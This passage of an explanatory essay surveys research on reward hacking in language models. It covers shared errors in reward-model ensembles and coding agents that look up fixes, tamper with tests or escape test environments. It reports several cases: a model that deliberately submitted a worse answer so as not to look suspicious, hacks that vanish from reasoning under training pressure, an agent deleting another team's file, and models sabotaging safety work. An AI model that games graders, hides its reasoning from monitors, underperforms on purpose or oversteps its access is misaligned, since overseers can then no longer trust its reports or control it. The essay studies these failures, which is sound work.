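Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to make high-scoring answers more likely through reinforcement learning. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. If a language model writes 64 equally good answers and the reward model's errors are random, the answer with the top score is the most overrated one. Reinforcement learning also causes a distribution shift, because the language model starts to produce kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons.

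To limit this, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the harm from errors in the reward grows exponentially as this penalty weakens. In theory, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and then rescales, where r is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies that answer's probability, before rescaling, by about 7 when λ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

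### Lowering the reward where models disagree

The reward model's errors look like ordinary epistemic uncertainty. It is trained on a limited set of comparisons, many reward models fit them about equally well, and those models may give different scores to an unusual answer. The remedy for this kind of uncertainty is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree.

Developers have several rules for combining the scores. They can take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one pessimistic reward:

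−c log(average of e^(−r/c)),

where a smaller c makes the rule more cautious. A very large c gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. If eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −1, the average is 1.4 and the lowest score is −1. With c at 1, the pessimistic reward is about 0.43.

But if all ten models give the answer 2 points, the pessimistic reward is also 2, whatever the value of c, because the formula lowers the reward only when the models disagree. Hahami and colleagues accept that their formula is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it. That estimate is often rough. With five models, the typical error in the variance is about 71 percent, even if the scores follow a bell curve.

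### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the remedy on T5, a family of language models that are small by today's standards. They pretrained five copies on general text, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on human judgements, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles faithfully.

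On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they correctly predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed much more in the answers they ranked highest. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, but they also overrated one another's top-ranked answers.

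The researchers therefore compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members had different pretraining and one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They used each ensemble to choose among candidate summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
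|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Ensembling helped, especially when the members had less in common. The same was true in reinforcement learning, where training against a single reward model most often produced answers that scored higher on the training reward but lower with the larger model. But the larger model had learned from the same comparisons, so it might have shared some of the errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues scored the answers with PaLM 2 instead, which had not seen those comparisons, they found more reward hacking.

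Several reward hacks persisted even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the human comparisons were lists. After reinforcement learning, the language model trained on the ensemble's score gave lists roughly 50 percent of the time, as did those trained on three of the ensemble's five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Models trained for faithfulness wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because fewer specific claims meant fewer chances to be wrong.

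Lists were about equally common among the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected, so a developer who checked the data for such problems by counting lists would have found no bias towards them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

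### What averaging can't remove

A small calculation shows why the hacks survived. Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part, which is the same for every model, and an individual part, which is independent of the others. If both parts have a variance of 1, a single model's error has a variance of 2. Averaging n models divides the individual part by n but leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the average's error is

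1 + 1/n.

The models' disagreement, measured as the expected variance of their scores around their own average, is (n − 1)/n.

| Reward models | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The last column depends only on the individual part. If the shared variance were 100 instead of 1, the average would be far less reliable, but the disagreement would be the same.

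*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. Suppose five reward models all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five models overrate it by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so finding the shared error requires either information from outside the ensemble or extra assumptions.

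The variance of the errors also limits how much a search for high scores can exploit them. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance v, and a developer keeps the best-scoring of K answers, the score will overstate the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. For 64 answers and the variances above, the limit is about 4.1 points with one reward model, 3.2 with five and 2.9 with infinitely many. The first four extra models therefore provide most of the possible reduction.

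Adding models to an ensemble reduces its overall error, but a larger fraction of the remaining error is shared by its members. Half of a single model's error variance is shared with the others. With five models, the shared part makes up 1/1.2, or five-sixths, of the average's error variance. On average, it also accounts for five-sixths of any overstatement in the chosen answer's score. With 25 models, both fractions rise to 96 percent.

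Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of reward models from the same training process grows, a language model trained on the ensemble's average score becomes as good as one trained on the process's long-run average reward. If that long-run average is correct, the ensemble removes reward hacking in the limit. If it is biased, the language model converges on the biased goal. They offer this as an explanation for the hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

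Afrin and Shihab's experiments suggest that real evaluators share many of their mistakes. In one test, four reward models reduced the error variance only about as much as 1.5 independent models would have. In another, five models scored 32 answers, written by a very small language model, to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10 percent of problems, although about 37 percent had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using five models instead of one improved the result by about three percentage points, but no more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

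### Newer versions of the remedy

Researchers have also tried to improve the uncertainty estimates themselves. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods on reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen3. Two use ensembles, one switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the score changes, and one calculates the uncertainty of the network's final layer. None was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method, and gains diminished with size, apparently because larger models were overconfident. The study didn't use the estimates in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which would have prevented reward hacking.

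One ensemble in that comparison trains several small networks on top of a single fixed language model. This takes little compute, but all the members depend on the same internal representation. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, such an ensemble will probably miss many errors that its members share.

A much more impressive figure comes from Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. An agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid that contained a goal worth 10 points and three traps worth 4 points each. The traps stood for reward hacking, since they earned points without serving the true objective. Singha's agent divided the estimated value of each move by

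1 + σ_m + σ_h,

where σ_m is the disagreement among its five value estimates and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. In the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 percent.

The method assumes that uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong. Singha partly built this into the simulation by programming one annotator's ratings to vary five times as much at the traps as elsewhere. Real annotators may all prefer the same long or neatly formatted answer, and σ_h would then be low exactly where the reward was wrong. The simulated annotators explain only part of the result. On a smaller grid, the method reduced trap visits from about 16 per episode to 4 without them and to nearly zero with them.

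Caution also lowered the agent's reward, which averaged 1.23 on the large grid. Walking straight to the goal would have earned 8.2, after a penalty of 0.1 for each of the 18 moves, so the agent probably avoided most of the traps but didn't often reach the goal.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used evaluators that had less in common than Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. They gave a small Qwen3 model school mathematics problems and asked an evaluator, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to fill its solutions with empty phrases such as "the only logical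 conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the model itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Training became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run. Most of the evaluators accepted the same empty reasoning, even though different organisations had built them.

A small amount of outside information worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the true answer on 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 percent, accuracy fell only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. If the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 99 percent, the reward is about −0.01, but at 1 percent it is about −4.6. One confident rejection therefore lowers the total reward as much as about 460 confident approvals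 do.

### Redundant parts that fail together

Reliability engineers call this problem a common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail at once for the same reason, such as a flood that reaches both of a plant's backup generators. The beta-factor model represents it with a single number, β, the share of a part's failures that have a common cause.

Suppose two redundant parts each fail with probability 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01², or 0.01 percent. If β is 0.1, a shared cause disables both with probability 0.001, and each also fails on its own with probability 0.009. The chance that both fail is then about

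0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or about 0.11 percent, which is eleven times as high. A third part with the same weakness barely helps, because the probability can't fall below 0.001.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

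Six of the programs never failed, and every one succeeded on more than 99 percent of cases. But programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on one case in 100, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight independent failures on the same case anywhere in the million cases would have been only about one in 5,000.

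Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. In a 1990 follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson concluded that minor changes to how the programs were developed would do little to reduce these correlated failures.

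Some advocates of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only whether the failures were statistically independent. Their experiment and the one by Eisenstein and colleagues both show that multiplying the failure rates of similar parts gives a much too optimistic result, but they do not show that voting or ensembles are useless.

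Knight and Leveson had earlier made a point similar to Afrin and Shihab's proof. Some engineers had proposed testing two programs by running both on many cases and assuming that they were right whenever they agreed. But two programs that share an error also agree, so Knight and Leveson pointed out that earlier experiments that relied on agreement could have missed such errors. They acknowledged that their own comparison with a separate program could still have missed an error common to all 28 programs, but they thought this very unlikely.

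Engineers also can't easily establish independence by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. By the earlier calculation for a record with no failures, engineers would need about three billion cases without a joint failure to show that two programs fail together on less than one case in a billion.

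### A better explanation than the three categories

Common-cause failure concerns what several parts share, and what the reward models shared determined the outcome here. Like the coin in CoinRun, the bias towards lists could be classed as epistemic or ontological uncertainty, depending on what the developer had considered, but the ensemble would have produced the same lists either way.

The category of common-cause failure, by contrast, predicts the pattern of the results. Models with shared pretraining should fail together more often than models without it, and they did. Adding models to the ensemble should bring smaller and smaller gains, and disagreement between models should reveal their individual errors but miss the shared ones. A developer can make these predictions from how the models were built, without knowing which reward hacks will appear.

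In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the beta factor in this way to AI systems that check other AI systems. They ask whether the two systems share a model family, alignment training data, tools, safety filters or hosting, much as safety engineers use structured checklists to estimate β for hardware. But they warn that systems with no shared parts may still fail on the same difficult cases, as the students' programs did. They also cite a measurement in which the votes of nine language-model judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

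The same reasoning affects which safeguards are worth adding. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5 percent chance that both fail. Adding a weaker one that fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the first, leaves only a 2 percent chance. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers often favour safety techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if they fail more often.

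The concept of common cause doesn't identify the error that the reward models share, and anyone can attribute a joint failure to a common cause afterwards. A β measured on ordinary answers will also be too low, because training makes answers that exploit the shared errors more common, whereas hardware fails without anyone searching for its weaknesses. On balance, common cause still explains the ensemble results much better than the three categories do. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty does help in choosing a remedy, since reward models trained on more of the same comparisons could keep the same bias, while a few true answers from another source can correct it.

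### What developers could have known in advance

Developers could have classified part of the failure beforehand. They knew that reward models learned from limited comparisons, so they could reasonably treat the models' individual errors as epistemic. The shared errors had no settled category, but Gleave and Irving anticipated their source. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the pair reported disappointing results from reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the members' shared pretraining was responsible. They reached this correct prediction by asking what the models had in common.

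Disagreement among the reward models, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, gave only a partial warning. It rose during reinforcement learning, which was a sign of trouble, but it didn't reveal the hacks on which the models agreed. (The measure had failed even more completely in Young's networks, where disagreement was close to zero while the uncertainty remained.) Simple counts would have worked better, because a developer who tracked the length of answers and the share of lists would have seen both move far outside the range of the human comparisons. Those counts can't reveal a hack that affects neither, however.

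The recommended remedy worked for individual errors but not for shared ones. In mathematics, a few true answers can make up for this, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges, from different model families, that might replace the answer key. The correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two would often have given a developer opposite advice on correcting the reward models.

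## Coding models that cheat on their tests

Developers can usually check a program by running tests, which they can't do with an answer to an open-ended question. This lets them train and score a coding agent without predicting what people would think of its work. But the agent works on a computer that may also hold the tests, the scoring software or the answers. It can pass by reading or tampering with them, and a reward based only on passing will strengthen that behaviour.

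### Looking up the repair

The bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, come from real open-source projects. Programmers fixed them long ago, so later versions of each project contain the answer. This did little harm when researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, because a language model then typically received a bug report and some code as text, wrote a repair, and could not look at anything else. Agents that can type commands can look further. In September 2025, a researcher at Meta reported on the benchmark's public discussion page that some agents had searched a project's stored history and found the later fix.

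NIST, the US standards agency, uses SWE-bench Verified to illustrate what it calls solution contamination. This happens when an agent solves a task using information that its testers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in a realistic setting, such as a later version of the code it is fixing.

Researchers had foreseen the general problem long before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking among five practical problems and describes an imagined cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision. SWE-bench's designers withheld the tests used to judge each repair, so they had probably considered that a model might fit its code to them. The project history seems to have been overlooked because models could use it to cheat only after testers replaced models that wrote text with agents that ran commands.

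For testers who had never considered the history, the uncertainty was ontological. After the report it was epistemic, since the testers knew that agents could look up fixes there but didn't know how often this happened. Once testers have measured a rate, whether an agent cheats on a particular run may look like chance.

Deleting the later history from the agent's copy of the project closes this loophole, but agents have found other ways to get the answers. In July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR, an organisation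 that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. Hiding the tests shows that somebody had expected cheating, but it didn't stop the model from getting information about them.

### Counting the cheats

Testers can count a kind of cheating once they know what to look for, but will probably miss some of it. NIST searched records of past runs with an automated tool and had people confirm each successful cheat, but warned that the tool may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, uses an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute defines cheating as any step that goes outside the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules. It tested the monitor on examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how much it misses,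 and treats the cheating rates the monitor finds as lower bounds.

Suppose such a monitor catches 80 percent of the known examples and flags 4 percent of runs. If it raises no false alarms, the corrected rate is 5 percent. But the correction covers only the kinds of cheating that people had recognised. Both rates omit any kind that neither the people nor the monitor recognised, much as an error common to all of Knight and Leveson's programs would have gone unnoticed.

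*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by planting loopholes, so that software can tell automatically whether an agent used one. This still measures only loopholes that the testers thought of. But the benchmark also varies how much the agent's instructions reveal about them, so it can test whether a warning about known exploits also prevents exploits that the warning doesn't anticipate. An exploit can therefore be an ontological uncertainty for the person who wrote the instructions even though the person who planted it knew about it.

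The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that these use 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. The tracker and the two news reports give these rates:

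| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. If Gray Swan ran the same models on the same scenarios again, it would probably get similar numbers. Someone choosing between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash for similar work has good reason to expect less cheating from Astra.

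The rate is less informative about any one new task because two very different models can have the same rate, as with the erratic and steady coding agents. A model that cheats on 4 percent of its attempts at every scenario has the same rate as one that always cheats on one scenario and never on the other 24. On a new task, the second model will probably never cheat, but if the task triggers its cheating, it will cheat every time.

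Repeating each scenario five times helps distinguish these two models, but it doesn't add new tasks. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample and a model cheated consistently on only one, it could still cheat on up to about 18 percent of all such tasks, at the 95 percent confidence used earlier for clean test records. But the scenarios aren't a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them to measure cheating. Much ordinary work may offer less temptation to cheat, but some may contain loopholes that no test includes.

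Further training can also change the rate. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot memorise them during training. A developer could still train a model on similar scenarios, which might improve its score more than its behaviour elsewhere.

### Agents that see one another cheat

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presented Gray Swan's results with the question "The end of reward hacking?" Experiments from the previous month suggest it is too early to conclude that reward hacking has ended, because agents that seldom cheat alone may cheat often around other agents.

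*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of one another's submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

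Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

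A cheating rate measured on single agents can therefore be far too low for a team. If each of 100 agents independently had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent, and the expected number of cheats would be 0.8. But if the other agents can see the first cheat and copy it, the number could be much higher. The shared record acts as a common cause, like the pretraining that the reward models shared.

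### Training that hid the shortcuts

Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and if a model plans to cheat, the plan often appears there. Monitors rely heavily on this written reasoning to detect cheating. But if training also rewards or penalizes what the reasoning contains, the plans may stop appearing in it even though the model still carries them out.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

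Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26 percent rise reflects an equal rise in shortcuts. It would have left about 11 shortcuts unmentioned at the start, and about 46 out of 126 by the end. A developer who judged progress by counting hacking-related words would have seen a fall of 61 percent, while the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run with this pressure on the reasoning removed, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure caused the fall, though two runs can also differ by chance.

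Checking for suspiciously good results can also miss cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe an incident in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its reasoning included the statement that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers can also monitor a network's internal activity. For Claude Opus 4.8, such a monitor found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning had mentioned grading. That monitor might stay useful for longer if nobody trains the model to avoid setting it off.

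### Siding with the grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

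The researchers changed the model's beliefs instead of its tasks. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about an invented world. In one world, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in code, while users preferred explicit loops. In another, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set of documents and compared how often the two copies used the compact form. The gap is

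R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of programs that use it. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

The researchers had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early trials that taught models only one party's preference, some models inferred that the others agreed. To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each model served.

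They then tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish the job only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while others had learned the reverse.

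| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot already broke the promise almost as often as it did in the 87 percent condition, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task.

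Tests of coding style gave similar results. Across 14 evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader generally increased during training, while choices between the other parties changed little. Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. The amount or kind of training may matter, but two models aren't enough to tell.

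If a model seeks reward, a low rate of cheating is harder to interpret. The late o3 snapshot kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so it might have looked trustworthy on a test that it took to be grading honesty. Gray Swan's 0.8 percent cheating rate for Astra, taken by itself, could come from a model that avoids cheating in general or from one that avoids it only where it expects a grader to object.

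### When variety favours the wrong goal

Moving a few coins worked in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the wall then missed its reward. Reward-seeking has no equally simple fix, because a model that follows its grader loses nothing when the grader is right and gains when it is wrong. The same is true of the agent in Friedl and colleagues' example that learned to predict the engineer's judgement. Widening the range of training situations is the standard remedy for a goal that only happens to match the intended one, but Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that it may not remove reward-seeking.

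Training on more varied environments could even make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover reward-seeking, because following the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. If so, spreading a fixed training budget over more environments might favour reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one.

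A rough count shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training episodes, spread evenly over its environments. A trick that works in only one environment has at most 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are 10 environments, and at most 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader checks and satisfying it, has 10,000 chances in both cases. This difference depends on the total being fixed, because if the developer ran 1,000 episodes in every environment, the local trick would keep its 1,000 chances however many environments there were.

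Doing what the developers intended also works in most environments, so variety helps that strategy too. Variety mainly suppresses tricks that work in only a few environments, and doesn't determine which general strategy replaces them. Measurements may eventually help researchers work that out. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

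Training on more varied data, the usual advice for epistemic uncertainty, is therefore sound when the wrong goal depends on an incidental feature such as the end of a level. It helps much less when the wrong goal is the reward itself, because adding environments with the same grader, like adding standard CoinRun levels, doesn't separate the wrong goal from the intended one. Developers then need information about the right behaviour that doesn't come through the grader.

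### Whether reward hacking is ontological

Many particular reward hacks are cases of ontological uncertainty, because developers keep finding exploits they hadn't imagined, but reward hacking as a general kind of failure is not. The cleaning robot example appeared in 2016, and Cotra in 2022 and Carlsmith in 2023 wrote about models that might come to pursue reward, years before anyone measured the tendency in o3.

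A team testing agents on SWE-bench early in 2025 could therefore have put "some route to the answers that we haven't listed" on its list of hazards, much like the "unknown" row in Gansch and Adee's table. That entry wouldn't have identified the project history as the route, but it would have been a good reason to disconnect the agent from the internet and give it only the files it needed. Those steps would have closed the loophole even if nobody had predicted it. They are harder to take when an agent's job requires access to the internet and other people's files.

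The remedy for ontological uncertainty is to study the system in use and extend the model of it. This worked for the project history once somebody had noticed the problem, but it couldn't prevent the first case. Training that rewards or penalizes an AI model's written reasoning can also make later cases harder to notice.

Neither category provided a measurement that would have risen before the first exploit. Cheating rates can be measured only after someone recognises what to count, and a model that consistently exploits the same loophole may not look uncertain. The gap that Højmark and colleagues measured is closer to an early warning, because it grew during training and doesn't require a list of exploits. However, they first had to suspect that a model might be following its grader before they could measure it.

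## Narrow training that made models broadly misaligned

Researchers had written about reward hacking for years before coding agents began looking up their answers, but it is harder to find anyone who predicted the failure that Betley, Tan and colleagues described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, deceived users and argued that AI should enslave humans. When testers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and explained each choice.

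The researchers called this emergent misalignment, a term that now covers any broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw.

### The same code with a different request

To find the cause, the researchers varied the training data. When they replaced the insecure code with secure code, the misalignment disappeared. Most of it also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but had users ask for it as material for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore depended on both the insecure code and whether the assistant had a good reason to write it.

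Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently from the insecure-code model, so the insecure-code model hadn't merely lost its habit of refusing such requests. Training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, also caused some misalignment, while training on lists that a model had produced under harmless instructions did not. Another model, trained to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger, was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so testing it without the trigger would have revealed nothing wrong.

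GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and coherent answers below 30 counted as misaligned. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, it did so about 6 percent of the time, so the choice of questions probably explains much of the first rate.

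The effect varied between models. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the 2026 Nature version of the paper, reports more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. The paper's *Peer Review File* cites a later measurement of 48 percent for GPT-4.1.

Even the worst of these models gave acceptable answers about half the time. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, thinks this happens because fine-tuning breaks up the assistant's single helpful character, leaving a mixture of that character and several bad ones (interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*). That would fit the version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code that gave five incompatible answers about who it was.

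### When the narrow flaw is cheating

Hardly any developer would train a product on insecure code, as one of Nature's referees pointed out, but many train models on tasks that allow cheating. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks and found that the models then misbehaved in other ways. The effect was stronger in the larger of two Qwen3 models, according to the Nature supplement. When researchers at OpenAI studied reward hacks in real coding tasks, their models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned (*Peer Review File*).

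MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, stayed closer to ordinary practice by training a Claude model with the company's usual kind of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. Evans told 80,000 Hours that when a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it really wanted reward, then answered that it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers used it as a coding assistant on a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work.

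Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. In some runs the model learned to cheat, and by the end of those runs it was cheating almost every time. Its scores for blackmail, framing a colleague and other misbehaviour rose as it learned to cheat, but didn't rise in runs where it never learned.

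They also tested a remedy from MacDiarmid and colleagues called inoculation prompting. During training, they added an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. This resembles the security class result, where changing the request kept the same code from causing broader misalignment. The remedy may not be dependable, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

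### What the survey asked

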